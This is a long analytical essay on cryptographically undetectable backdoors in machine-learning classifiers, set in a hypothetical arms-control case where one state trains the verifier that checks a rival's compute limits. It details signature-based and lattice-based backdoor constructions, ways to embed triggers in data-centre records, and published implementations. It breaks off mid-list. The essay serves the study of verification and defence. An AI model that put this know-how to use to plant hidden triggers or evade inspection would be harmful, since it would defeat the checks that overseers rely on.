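# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and trust between rival states

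## The problem of accepting a verifier that a rival has trained

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. The party that trains a model can plant one, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that for some kinds of model no feasible inspection will find it. Most work on the subject is about companies that buy models from suppliers they have no particular reason to trust. The same problem arises, with more at stake, when two rival states agree to limit their AI programmes and want to use a model to help judge whether each is complying.

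In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Two months later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

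Goodwill is perhaps enough to support a state's promise about its own chain of command, but it is harder to rely on for a limit on how powerful a model either side may build, because the side that cheats gets ahead. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could give the two countries more scope to cooperate on risks that cross borders.

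### A limit on training runs, and a model that checks it

Suppose that two states, A and B, agree that neither will carry out a training run that uses more than a set amount of total computation. Each allows its AI data centres to be fitted with meters that log how much power the chips draw and taps that copy a sample of the traffic between machines. A verifier model reads the records from each site and answers either "within the limit" or "over the limit". State A trained this model, which judges A's own sites as well as B's.

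Such records can distinguish training from other work because training moves far more data between groups of chips. Groups training one model together must keep exchanging corrections to the whole model, whereas groups answering users' questions only take in and send out short pieces of text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Training it across groups of 128 chips would move about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction for each group. Answering questions with it would need about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

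That gap is large enough for a fixed threshold to work without a trained model, but it can shrink. Scher and Thiergart estimate that published methods for training over slow connections could cut the traffic to about 13 megabytes per second, which leaves a factor of roughly 150 before anyone tries to disguise the training. Power draw looks even easier to fake, since a state might only have to run its training 20% slower to make it resemble ordinary use. The checker therefore has to find a faint pattern in noisy records while an opponent with a national budget tries to hide it. People usually train classifiers for such tasks because nobody knows how to write the rule down.

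Baker and colleagues compare AI auditors with two other ways to run the technical tests, fixed software and human auditors. Fixed software requires its writers to anticipate a great deal. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they may see closely guarded secrets, such as the weights and code of a state's best models. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be verifiably wiped. They consider having assessors live and work in isolated facilities for years afterwards, but conclude that this would be unworkable in most cases.

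The scale of verification is also a difficulty. Baker and colleagues think that small margins of error may require a sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which means millions of devices. Harack and colleagues conclude that checking detailed rules on AI development requires "heavily automated scrutiny". Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted AI models to sift material such as video surveillance of data centres, partly for secrecy and partly because there would be too much for human staff. None of this proves that the automated part must be a trained model, but it makes the offer of one hard to dismiss.

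### How training can leave a second behaviour behind

A model of this kind is a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, A needs code, data and a source of randomness. The code fixes the shape of the formula and the procedure for adjusting the weights. The data are past records labeled with the right answers, for instance from sites where someone knew what the chips were doing. The weights start at random values, which a computer derives from a short random string called the seed.

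Training then repeats one step a great many times. The code feeds a batch of records through the formula, measures how wrong the answers are, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If w stands for the weights, L(w) for the error and η for a small step size, the update is

w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where ∇L(w), the gradient, gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. What comes out at the end is a list of numbers. No person wrote the rule by which the model tells a forbidden run from a permitted one, and in general no person can read that rule off the list.

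If A is dishonest, it could alter the code, slip doctored examples into the training data, pick starting weights that only look random, or edit the weights after training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-back applications and finds it as accurate as the firm claimed. But Snoogle can change any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. It could sell this to customers as a "profile-cleaning" service.

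"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor by comparing honest training with a dishonest version. Honest training produces a classifier h, which assigns each input x one of two values, +1 or −1. The dishonest version consists of two procedures. The first produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret, the backdoor key. The second takes the key and any input x, and returns an input x′ that is close to x but gets the opposite answer: h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The change that turns x into x′ is the trigger. In other backdoors the trigger is a fixed feature, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. The definition is alarming because it covers every input, so the holder of the key does not have to hope that the model errs on the case at hand.

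### What the monitored state could do with the key

To cheat the bank, a borrower has to find Snoogle and pay it. In the treaty case A plays both roles, because it holds the backdoor key and also shapes the records that the model reads by deciding what its data centres run and when.

If one of A's sites is carrying out a forbidden run that the model would classify as "over the limit", A can use the key to work out a small change to the records that would reverse the verdict, and then have the site produce it. The site might pad some of the messages between machines with a few extra bytes, or run a pointless calculation at chosen moments to alter the power draw slightly. The model then classifies the run as "within the limit", even though the sensors work properly, the records are genuine, and the model is the same one that B inspected.

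A faces practical constraints that a loan applicant does not. A can control its own network traffic down to the bit because a network log is digital, but a power meter adds noise and rounding, so a trigger carried in power readings has to survive both. A must also produce the trigger during the run, because it cannot edit the records later. These constraints limit what the trigger can look like, but B would be unwise to rely on them without knowing how A designed it.

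A backdoor also needs to be treated differently from ordinary error, because the misses it causes are not independent. Scher and Thiergart argue that a high miss rate may be tolerable in classifiers that screen the use of AI models for banned content, since a serious violation needs many queries and catching one is enough. This is persuasive if the errors are independent. A model that misses nine violating records in ten would then miss every record of a hundred-record violation only about once in 38,000 times. With a backdoor, however, A can put the trigger on all hundred records, and the model will miss them all.

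A can also use the key to make B look guilty. Baker and colleagues list how a state might respond to ambiguous signs of a violation: ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary pause of computing clusters, or impose partial penalties. A might want to do any of these to a rival that has done nothing wrong, and a false "over the limit" result would give it grounds to do so.

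Hiding is the abuse that B should fear most. Framing B is harder, because A does not run B's sites and has to get its trigger into their records from outside. A could pose as a customer of a data centre that serves the public, or supply software or parts that B uses. It could instead tie the backdoor to something that occurs naturally at B's sites and not at A's, but then B would probably see false alarms as soon as it tried the model on its own records. B also knows the truth about its own conduct, even if it cannot prove it to others without opening the site. It has only the verdict and whatever other evidence it can gather about A's sites.

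### What an inspector can see, and what it can compute

B, the inspector, must decide whether to rely on a model it did not train. How much B can find out depends first on its access. With black-box access, B can only submit records and see the answers. With white-box access, B has the model's full description, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues use the two terms for the powers of whoever is looking for the backdoor, while much of the earlier literature uses them for the attacker's powers.

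White-box access shows B the model's weights, which determine everything the model will ever do. If the model has a backdoor, it is somewhere in those weights, but finding it is hard. B cannot examine every possible record, because even a tiny record of 256 bits has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, which is more than any computer will ever get through. B's assurance therefore depends on what it can find out in a feasible amount of time.

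Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the problem, n. When n is 256, a procedure that takes n³ steps needs about 17 million, which a modern computer can handle easily, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps is infeasible. A problem is hard, as the term is used here, if every efficient procedure has at most a vanishingly small chance of solving it. The standard example is factoring. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Much of the encryption in daily use depends on the hardness of this problem or others like it.

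Cryptographers believe these problems are hard because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. Security proofs are based on this assumption. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break the system could also, with a little extra work, solve the hard problem, so breaking the system is at least as difficult.

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this kind of argument to backdoors. A backdoor is undetectable, under a stated kind of access, if every efficient test flags the backdoored model and an honestly trained one with almost the same probability, with a difference that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. They prove that such backdoors exist for any classifier under black-box access, and for certain simple kinds of network under white-box access. They warn anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party that the risks of a planted backdoor "must be assumed". A clean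 inspection therefore gives B only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, because it rules out only a carelessly planted one, and A, as a rival state, has strong reasons to be careful.

### Trusting tools that the other side built

Researchers studying how to verify AI agreements have considered the problem of rigged equipment in depth. Baker and colleagues warn that power sensors and network taps could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They recommend designs that are as simple as possible, the same for all parties, open to scrutiny from both sides, and perhaps jointly developed. They also recommend physically scanning the devices and fully dismantling a random sample.

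Arms control has precedents for inspecting a rival's equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The observed state may inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or provide its own aircraft for the other side to use. Inspection works there because people know what an aircraft with the agreed sensors should look like and can check the actual aircraft against that standard. B has no such standard for a model that A has trained, because it has only the weights A hands over and nothing to compare them with.

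The reports have less to offer on models. Harack and colleagues discuss a "Who watches the watchers?" problem. A state could use secret tests to probe its rival's systems for military weaknesses, such as a failure to recognise a particular camouflage pattern, so someone has to check the tests, and someone else has to check the checkers. They suggest partial remedies, including assessors from neutral countries, but leave a robust answer to others.

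Scher and Thiergart propose two contrasting arrangements. In one, a country must run a classifier developed by its rival on its own systems, without knowing how the classifier works, so that it cannot learn to evade it. This is close to A's offer, and it gives the receiving state even less than white-box access. In the other, the two countries jointly design an "Evaluations Bot" to test each other's models, which gives both confidence that the bot has no backdoor for leaking secrets.

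The second arrangement is more attractive, but it depends entirely on the design process, because working together does not by itself stop either side from cheating. Bucknall and colleagues list backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure among the harms that cooperation between rivals makes possible. They still judge verification research to be one of the more suitable areas for cooperation, and cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union collaborated on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War.

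Before answering A, B therefore needs to find out whether the impossibility results rule out every verifier model that one party has trained alone, or only certain models under certain conditions of use. If B turns the offer down and proposes joint training instead, it also needs to know beforehand which methods would stop either state from planting a backdoor.

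## Testing the model on inputs, and why a signature-based backdoor passes

The easiest way for B to check A's model is to collect records for which it knows the right answer, submit them and count the mistakes. This requires only black-box access. B should choose the records itself and keep them from A, since A could train the model to pass a test it knew in advance.

### What a clean test result is worth

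Suppose the model gives the wrong answer on a share p of records, and B draws N records at random. The chance that all N tests miss the fault is

(1 − p)^N.

If p is 1 in 1,000, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tests, 0.7% after 5,000, and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. If the model makes no mistake in N tests, B can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. Testing is therefore a very effective check on ordinary error, since a million tests without a mistake would put the error rate below about three in a million at that confidence level.

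Suppose A has made the model go wrong only when 64 particular bits of a record match a secret pattern. If those bits are random in B's test records, p is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. A million tests then have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of hitting the pattern. At a billion tests a second, B would need roughly 400 years for an even chance, and each bit A adds to the pattern doubles that time.

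Random tests measure how often the model errs on records like the ones B drew, but A will not draw its records at random. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise note that spot checks by the bank in their example measure accuracy well but miss bad behaviour on particular inputs that rarely occur.

B could test more cleverly by taking a record that the model gets right and changing it a little at a time to see whether the verdict changes. This doesn't help much either, as a simple mechanism that Goldwasser and colleagues use as a warm-up shows. The mechanism divides the record's bits into n groups and checks whether each group has an even or odd number of ones. If all n results match a secret pattern, the model takes its answer from one designated bit of the record. Otherwise it answers normally. A can make any record match the pattern by flipping at most one bit per group, and can choose the answer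 by setting the designated bit.

B cannot find the pattern step by step, because a record that matches in every group but one gets the same answer as a record that matches in half of them. Whatever strategy B uses, q tests find the pattern with probability at most q/2ⁿ. This bound follows from counting alone and doesn't assume that any problem is hard to compute.

Others can steal this mechanism from A. Someone reading the model's weights can find the pattern, and anyone who knows the grouping can work it out from a single triggered record. A would be giving its rival a working key to the backdoor. A needs a trigger that only it can produce, even if others may be able to recognise it.

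### What "undetectable" means exactly

Goldwasser and colleagues write honest training, dishonest training and the making of triggers as three efficient procedures:

Train(n) → h

Backdoor(n) → (h̃, bk)

Activate(x, bk) → x′

Here bk is the backdoor key, and x′ must lie within a fixed distance of x. The number n sets the level of security. A larger n makes the backdoor harder to find or copy but requires a longer trigger.

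In symbols, the backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T flags h] − Pr[T flags h̃]| ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) is negligible, the usual word for a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. The probabilities take in the random choices made in training as well as those of the test. For white-box undetectability, the inequality must hold even for tests that read the weights.

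"Undetectable" here means "looks like the output of Train", so the word has no meaning until someone specifies what honest training would have been. A model with an undetectable backdoor must also pass B's accuracy tests as often as an honest model does, to within a negligible difference, because otherwise B could use those tests to tell Backdoor's output from Train's.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature is a string of bits that only one party can make for a given message but anyone can check. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the signing key secret, and gives out the public key. It computes the signature from the signing key and the message. Anyone with the public key can then test whether a given string is a valid signature on that message. A phone does this before it installs an update, to check that the update came from the manufacturer. The signature depends on the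 message, so changing a single bit of the message makes the old signature invalid.

Signatures can be built from any one-way function, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. Before signing a single "yes" or "no", the signer picks two long random strings, s₀ for "no" and s₁ for "yes", and publishes f(s₀) and f(s₁). To sign "yes", the signer reveals s₁, and anyone can apply f to it and compare the result with the published value. To forge a "no", someone would have to reverse f to find a string that it maps to f(s₀). Practical schemes must also handle long messages and repeated use, and cryptographers proved decades ago that any one-way function is enough to build such a scheme.

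Cryptographers call a signature scheme strongly unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a new valid pair of message and signature. The forger gets the public key and can first request valid signatures on as many messages of its choice as it has time for. A second, different signature on a message that the signer has already signed also counts as a new pair.

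### Building the backdoor

A starts with an honest model h. It can be any kind of model, and A doesn't need the training data. A treats each record x as three parts, (m, y, σ): m is almost the whole record, y is a single bit, and σ is the last n bits, where n is the length of a signature. The altered model works like this:

h̃(m, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (m, y),

h̃(m, y, σ) = h(m, y, σ) otherwise.

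The public key is built into the model, and the signing key is the backdoor key. Let +1 stand for "over the limit" and −1 for "within the limit". To clear a record, A sets y to 1, signs (m, 1) and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, and the model answers "within the limit".

A neural network can check the signature itself, because its layers can compute anything that a circuit of logic gates can. The check runs alongside the original network, and a final switch selects either the original network's answer or the backdoor's. Goldwasser and colleagues show that with certain signature schemes the check needs only four layers, so adding it does not deepen a network that already has four or more.

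They prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is black-box undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the existence of one-way functions as the minimal cryptographic assumption.

The proof shows that an efficient test for the backdoor could be used to forge signatures. Suppose B had an efficient test T that could tell h̃ from h by submitting records. The two models give the same answer to every record that lacks a valid signature, so T can succeed only if it submits a record that has one. Someone who knows the public key but not the signing key could build h̃, since the construction uses nothing secret, then run T on it and check each record T submits until one has a valid signature. This would produce a forgery in little more time than the test takes, so if forging signatures is infeasible,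 no such test exists.

This covers every efficient test that relies on giving the model inputs and checking its answers, including tests nobody has thought of yet. It also covers tests for robustness. B might insist on a training procedure that guarantees no small change to a record can flip the verdict. The backdoored version of that procedure produces a model in which every record has a small change that flips the verdict, and B cannot distinguish this model from an honest one by testing inputs.

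### What B can do with a trigger it has seen

Suppose B later gets hold of some triggered records, say from a defector. B could learn from them to make its own if the backdoor uses the parity mechanism, but not if it uses signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues call this resistance to copying non-replicability. Each signature is valid only for the record it was made for, so moving it to a different record won't trigger the backdoor.

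The definition of non-replicability compares two people who each try to find a pair of nearby inputs to which the model gives opposite answers. Both have the model, but only the first can query A's Activate procedure for triggered versions of any inputs. The backdoor is non-replicable if the first person's chance of finding a new pair is at most negligibly higher than the second's. The proof relies on the second person being able to generate a fresh pair of keys, replace A's public key in the model with the new one, and make as many triggered examples as the first person could have requested. Any new pair found with the help of these examples must work without a signature, since a new signature would be a forgery, so it must also work on A's original model.

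The definition has to be a comparison because even models nobody has tampered with have adversarial examples, which are small input changes that fool them. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* objects that Goldwasser and colleagues never analyse whether someone without the key could find changes that work as well as the backdoor's. The criticism is fair, because if A's verifier model is fragile enough, A can search its own copy for weak points and hardly needs a backdoor.

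The backdoor is still worth having. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) consider a model that errs on 1% of random strings of d bits. Changing on the order of √d bits is then enough to turn almost any string into one the model gets wrong. For a record of 8 million bits, √d is about 2,800. But real records are not random strings, and an attacker would still have to find the nearby error. With a 512-bit signature, A changes at most 513 bits however long the record is, and computes them without any search.

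### Getting a signature into the meter records

In the treaty case, B submits its million records and gets the answers the honest model would have given. B accepts the model, and some months later A starts a forbidden run.

The theorem's construction assumes that A holds the finished record and can sign all of it. But a data centre's record contains unpredictable meter noise, and A has to emit the signature while the sensors are still recording. A can instead build the model to check a signature on something A knows in advance, such as the site's name and the date. B's tests still miss the backdoor, because a record without a valid signature gets the honest answer. But A loses some protection against copying, since a signature taken from one record would also work in any other record from the same site on the same day. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a looser version in which the trigger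 carries both the message and its signature, so B could paste a captured pair into any record.

Signatures in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, are only 64 bytes, or 512 bits, which A could encode in the lengths of 512 messages between machines. The taps copy only a sample of the traffic, so A would have to repeat the signature often enough for a sample to contain a whole one. A single wrong bit would invalidate the signature, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that errors can be repaired, make the trigger less brittle. The engineering looks tedious for A, but probably not hard.

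### A working version

Goldwasser and colleagues ran no experiments. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built and tested the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where the eye cannot see them, and placed a signature checker next to ResNet-18, a standard network.

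| Images | Signature scheme | Accuracy of clean model | Backdoored model, invalid trigger | Backdoored model, valid trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | Ed25519 | 92.26% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet (larger pictures, 1,000 classes) | Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet | Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The "invalid trigger" column covers images that carry the message and signature in the wrong place. Even when they were off by a single pixel, the model behaved normally. So an inspector who happened to test an input very close to a trigger would see nothing unusual, as the theory predicts.

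The experiment also showed that running time can be a clue to the backdoor. Extracting the hidden message and signature was slow, and with Dilithium2, whose signatures are 2,420 bytes long, it took up to 25.8 times as long as an ordinary classification. Formal black-box access covers only the model's answers, but an inspector who also timed them might wonder why a small network took so long. I would not expect a state to leave that clue in place, however, since it could use short signatures or build the check into the network's own layers, where it would take the same time on every input.

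### If someone breaks the signature scheme

The theorem requires only that some one-way function exists, but A has to pick a particular scheme, and that scheme can fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens a signature scheme called HAWK. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack recovers the key of a challenge version, HAWK-256, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The attack affects no systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they said the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum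 computers, are unaffected.

One of those standards is ML-DSA, which is based on Dilithium. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a new quantum attack on ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it remains unbroken. A cautious trainer could use ML-DSA, or require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

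Even a complete break of the signature scheme would barely help B test the model. An attack that recovers the signing key starts from the public key, which B cannot see without opening the model. A could also go back to a long secret pattern, which defeats black-box tests without any cryptography. The break would, however, end A's exclusive control of the backdoor, because anyone who had read the model could then make triggers too.

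### What B would find by opening the model

Goldwasser and colleagues make "no effort to hide" the signature check from an inspector with white-box access. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues state that the construction is not white-box undetectable, because someone with the weights could inspect the checking circuit. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also describes it as only black-box undetectable. B therefore has good reason to insist on access to the weights and to reject a model that contains a circuit A cannot explain.

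Even if B could see the circuit, it could not trigger the backdoor. The proof already assumes that a forger has the public key, so B gains nothing by reading the key from the weights, and no efficient procedure will find a record on which h̃ and h disagree. In a dispute, B would be accusing A of planting a backdoor without being able to show a single wrong verdict. A might reply that the circuit is a watermark, since Ngo and colleagues propose much the same arrangement of network and signature checker as a way for a company to prove that it owns a model.

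B's best evidence would be in the archive of records that A's sites have submitted. B can use the public key to check every record for a valid signature, and if it finds one, somebody with the signing key put it there. A trainer who expects the other side to read the weights would want to avoid that risk, either by obfuscating the model's signature check or by using a backdoor that has no separate circuit to find.

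## Reading the weights, and the backdoors proved to survive it

A backdoor with no separate circuit has to be hidden in weights that an honest model would have anyway. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant one in a type of network whose first layer is set at random and not changed by training. B can read every weight of such a network and all its training data and still have no efficient way to tell whether A planted a backdoor.

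### Random Fourier features

The network takes a record x made up of n numbers. (In the signature construction n stood for the security level. From here on it is the size of the record.) Before training, the code draws m lists of n random numbers, g₁ to gₘ, from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also draws m random offsets, b₁ to bₘ, between 0 and 1. Each list turns the record into a single number, or feature:

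φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The product gᵢ·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The model's verdict is the sign of a weighted sum of the features:

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

Training sets only the output weights, w₁ to wₘ. Rahimi and Recht introduced this method in 2007 as a substitute that needs less computation than kernel methods, which classify a record by its similarity to known examples. Records that lie close together get similar features, and with enough features a weighted sum can form complicated boundaries.

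### Hiding a direction in the random weights

A dishonest A starts by picking a secret list of n numbers, s, which is the backdoor key. It then draws the first layer so that every product gᵢ·s comes out very close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, A adds s to the record. A cosine repeats whenever its input grows by 2π, so the whole number makes no difference, while the half adds π and reverses the sign:

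φᵢ(x + s) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + π) = −φᵢ(x).

All m features reverse together, which reverses the verdict. This works whatever the output weights are, so B can't prevent it by insisting on a training method that makes them robust. The exceptions are records so near the boundary that small errors in the halves decide the outcome. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training leaves a large enough margin to avoid them.

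The doctored weights also have to pass for Gaussian ones. Honest weights can give any value of gᵢ·s, but the values from A's weights bunch together in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The weights are exactly Gaussian at right angles to s.

Goldwasser and colleagues make most entries of s zero, so that the trigger changes only a few entries of the record. If a record has 10,000 numbers and s has 100 non-zero entries, their construction gives s a length of 20 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The layers lie 0.05 apart, with about 80 of them within two standard deviations of the centre. Anyone who knows s can multiply the rows of the network's first layer by it and see these layers. Along almost any other direction, they blur into an ordinary bell curve.

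Many backdoor scanners look for a direction in which the numbers spread out more than they should. These scanners miss the layers, which are so thin and close together that they barely change the spread along s. B would have to search for the layering itself, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of non-zero entries in s.

### Why finding it would solve a lattice problem

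There are exponentially many directions, too many to check one by one, but a faster search might exist. The evidence against one comes from Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of finding a list of secret numbers from many linear equations in them, each slightly wrong. School algebra would quickly solve the equations if they were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with the errors.

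Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced a version with real numbers in *Continuous LWE* (2020). The solver receives pairs (y, z), in which y is a list of Gaussian numbers and

z = γ(y·u) + e, keeping only the part after the decimal point.

Here u is a secret direction, γ is a fixed scale and e is a small random error. The task is only to distinguish such pairs from pairs in which z is pure noise. Keeping only the lists y for which z is close to one half gives the layered distribution required for A.

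The problem is a credible basis for security because of its link to lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the standard hard problem is to find, at least roughly, the shortest step from one grid point to another. *Continuous LWE* proves that any efficient way to solve its problem would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating such lattice problems, including the hardest cases. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) derived the hardness directly from ordinary LWE, which extends the guarantee to lattice problems that are hard only for classical computers. Cryptographers have since built public-key encryption on the layered distribution, as *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) notes.

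Suppose B had an efficient test for the backdoor. Someone with a batch of lists that might be Gaussian or layered could use them as the first layer of a network, train the output weights honestly, and run B's test on the network. The test would reveal which kind of list they had used and so, by the chain of proofs, would help solve hard lattice problems. Like the proof for signatures, this one covers every efficient test, but here the test may also read the weights.

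Lattice problems also underlie the US government's main post-quantum standards. Martin reports that of the four papers on lattices Anthropic released on 30 November, one describes the impractical quantum attack on those standards, and the results in the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The assumption that lattice problems are hard therefore looks sound for now, but a treaty may last for decades. The layers are present in the weights, and a computer with unlimited time could find them. If lattice problems ever became easy to solve, B could test a stored copy of the model.

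### Honest code, honest data and doctored random numbers

In this construction, A cheats only when drawing the first layer. It can use the agreed code, data and method for setting the output weights. It could even give B a mathematical proof that it carried out every step of the computation correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the model could still contain the backdoor unless someone also certifies that the random numbers were really random, for instance by having the two states draw them jointly.

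This removes much of the reassurance B might get from watching A train the model. B could find suspicious examples in a poisoned data set or changed lines in an altered program. But a list of random numbers has no correct version to check it against, and B expects it to look like noise.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a version for networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The model outputs +1 if the average of its features exceeds a threshold. A draws first-layer weights that vary slightly more along a secret direction than along any other. Adding a multiple of that direction to a record spreads the inputs to the ReLU functions further above and below zero. Because ReLU replaces the negative inputs with zero, the average rises and crosses the threshold. The trigger can only change the output to +1, so A would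 want +1 to mean "within the limit".

Finding the secret direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, whose hardness rests on the planted clique conjecture. The conjecture is that if someone adds a hidden group who all know each other to a large random network of acquaintances, no efficient procedure can detect the group when it is much smaller than the square root of the number of people in the network. Researchers widely believe this, but they have scrutinized the lattice assumption far more because so much encryption depends on it.

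### The lattice backdoor in ordinary Python

Goldwasser and colleagues left open how hard their construction would be to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it using only numpy and scipy, two free scientific computing libraries. Their main model took records of 64 numbers as input, had 1,200 features and used a key with 10 non-zero entries. It classified 68.8% of untriggered records correctly, compared with 68.4% for a model without the backdoor trained on the same data.

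Adding the key reversed 86.9% of verdicts, though in theory it should reverse nearly all of them. A setting had made the layers too thick, so the products were too far from the halves. With thinner layers, the figure rose to 99.8–99.9%.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical checks, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, and none showed a significant difference from an honest model. The results held when they varied the share of non-zero entries in the key from 8% to 50%. They also compared two honest models and again found no difference, which is evidence that the checks don't raise false alarms. Collins and colleagues took it as a sign that the checks were sensitive enough, but showing that would require running them on a model with a backdoor known to be detectable.

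One of the checks on the weights looked for directions with an unusually large spread, but the layers barely change the spread. None of the checks searched for the layering itself, and the lattice proofs don't show whether such a search is hard in 10 dimensions. Collins and colleagues warn against treating their parameters as cryptographically meaningful, but their experiment shows that the mechanism works and takes no special skill to build. A state that also wanted security would use a key with many more non-zero entries.

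Reusing the key is risky for A even if the key is larger. The trigger is always the same shift, so anyone who sees a record both with and without it can subtract one from the other and get the key. B will not normally see both versions, but Collins and colleagues note that a shift recurring in many unrelated inputs could show up in stored logs. A could hide the shift better by sometimes subtracting the key instead of adding it, which reverses the verdict just as well and cancels out the change in the average, but the affected entries would still vary more than they should.

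If B suspected a particular list of numbers, it could check in seconds by multiplying the list by each row of the first layer. If all thousand products were close to a half, it could hardly be a coincidence. B would then have a working trigger and proof of what A had done. The signature backdoor gives B neither, even after B finds the circuit.

### What the key is worth

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their trigger is far smaller than the changes of around √n generally needed to fool an honestly trained classifier. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa dispute the trigger's value in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that someone without the key to the lattice backdoor can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides.

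A likely reason is that the features change over very short distances. For honest weights, the correlation between the features of two records a distance r apart is exp(−2π²r²), which is already below 1% when r is one half. The key in the example above has length 20, so a random step a fortieth as long would give the model almost unrelated features, and its output might well be close to a coin toss.

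The figures from Collins and colleagues support the same conclusion. A random fake key reversed 48.9% of verdicts in their main test. They present this as proof that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but it also means a cheat with no key could reverse about half of all verdicts at the first attempt. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five random shifts would reverse the verdict on more than 96% of records.

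B can therefore find a reason to refuse such a model, whether or not it contains a backdoor, by adding random shifts to its test records. B could also reject any record far outside the normal range. A model of this kind needs similar records to lie within a fraction of a unit of each other, so a shift of 20 would probably stand out.

The key still gives A one advantage in the treaty case. Without it, A would have to try out shifts on a finished record, and A cannot edit the meter readings afterwards. The key works on any record, so A can build the shift into the site's activity without knowing what noise the meters will add. The shift would have to be precise, since by the same formula an error of 0.2 in a shift of length 20 would more than halve the effect.

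### A measure of strength, and a stronger backdoor

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa propose to measure a backdoor by comparing what its owner can do with what everyone else can do. Their own backdoor produces pairs of different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output, so the measure is

strength = (smallest output difference anyone can efficiently reach without the key) / (largest output difference the key ever leaves).

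A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an ability nobody else has, but the lattice backdoor's strength is below 1.

Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is an m-by-n table of Gaussian random numbers, with m smaller than n, and training leaves it alone. It compresses n inputs into m numbers.
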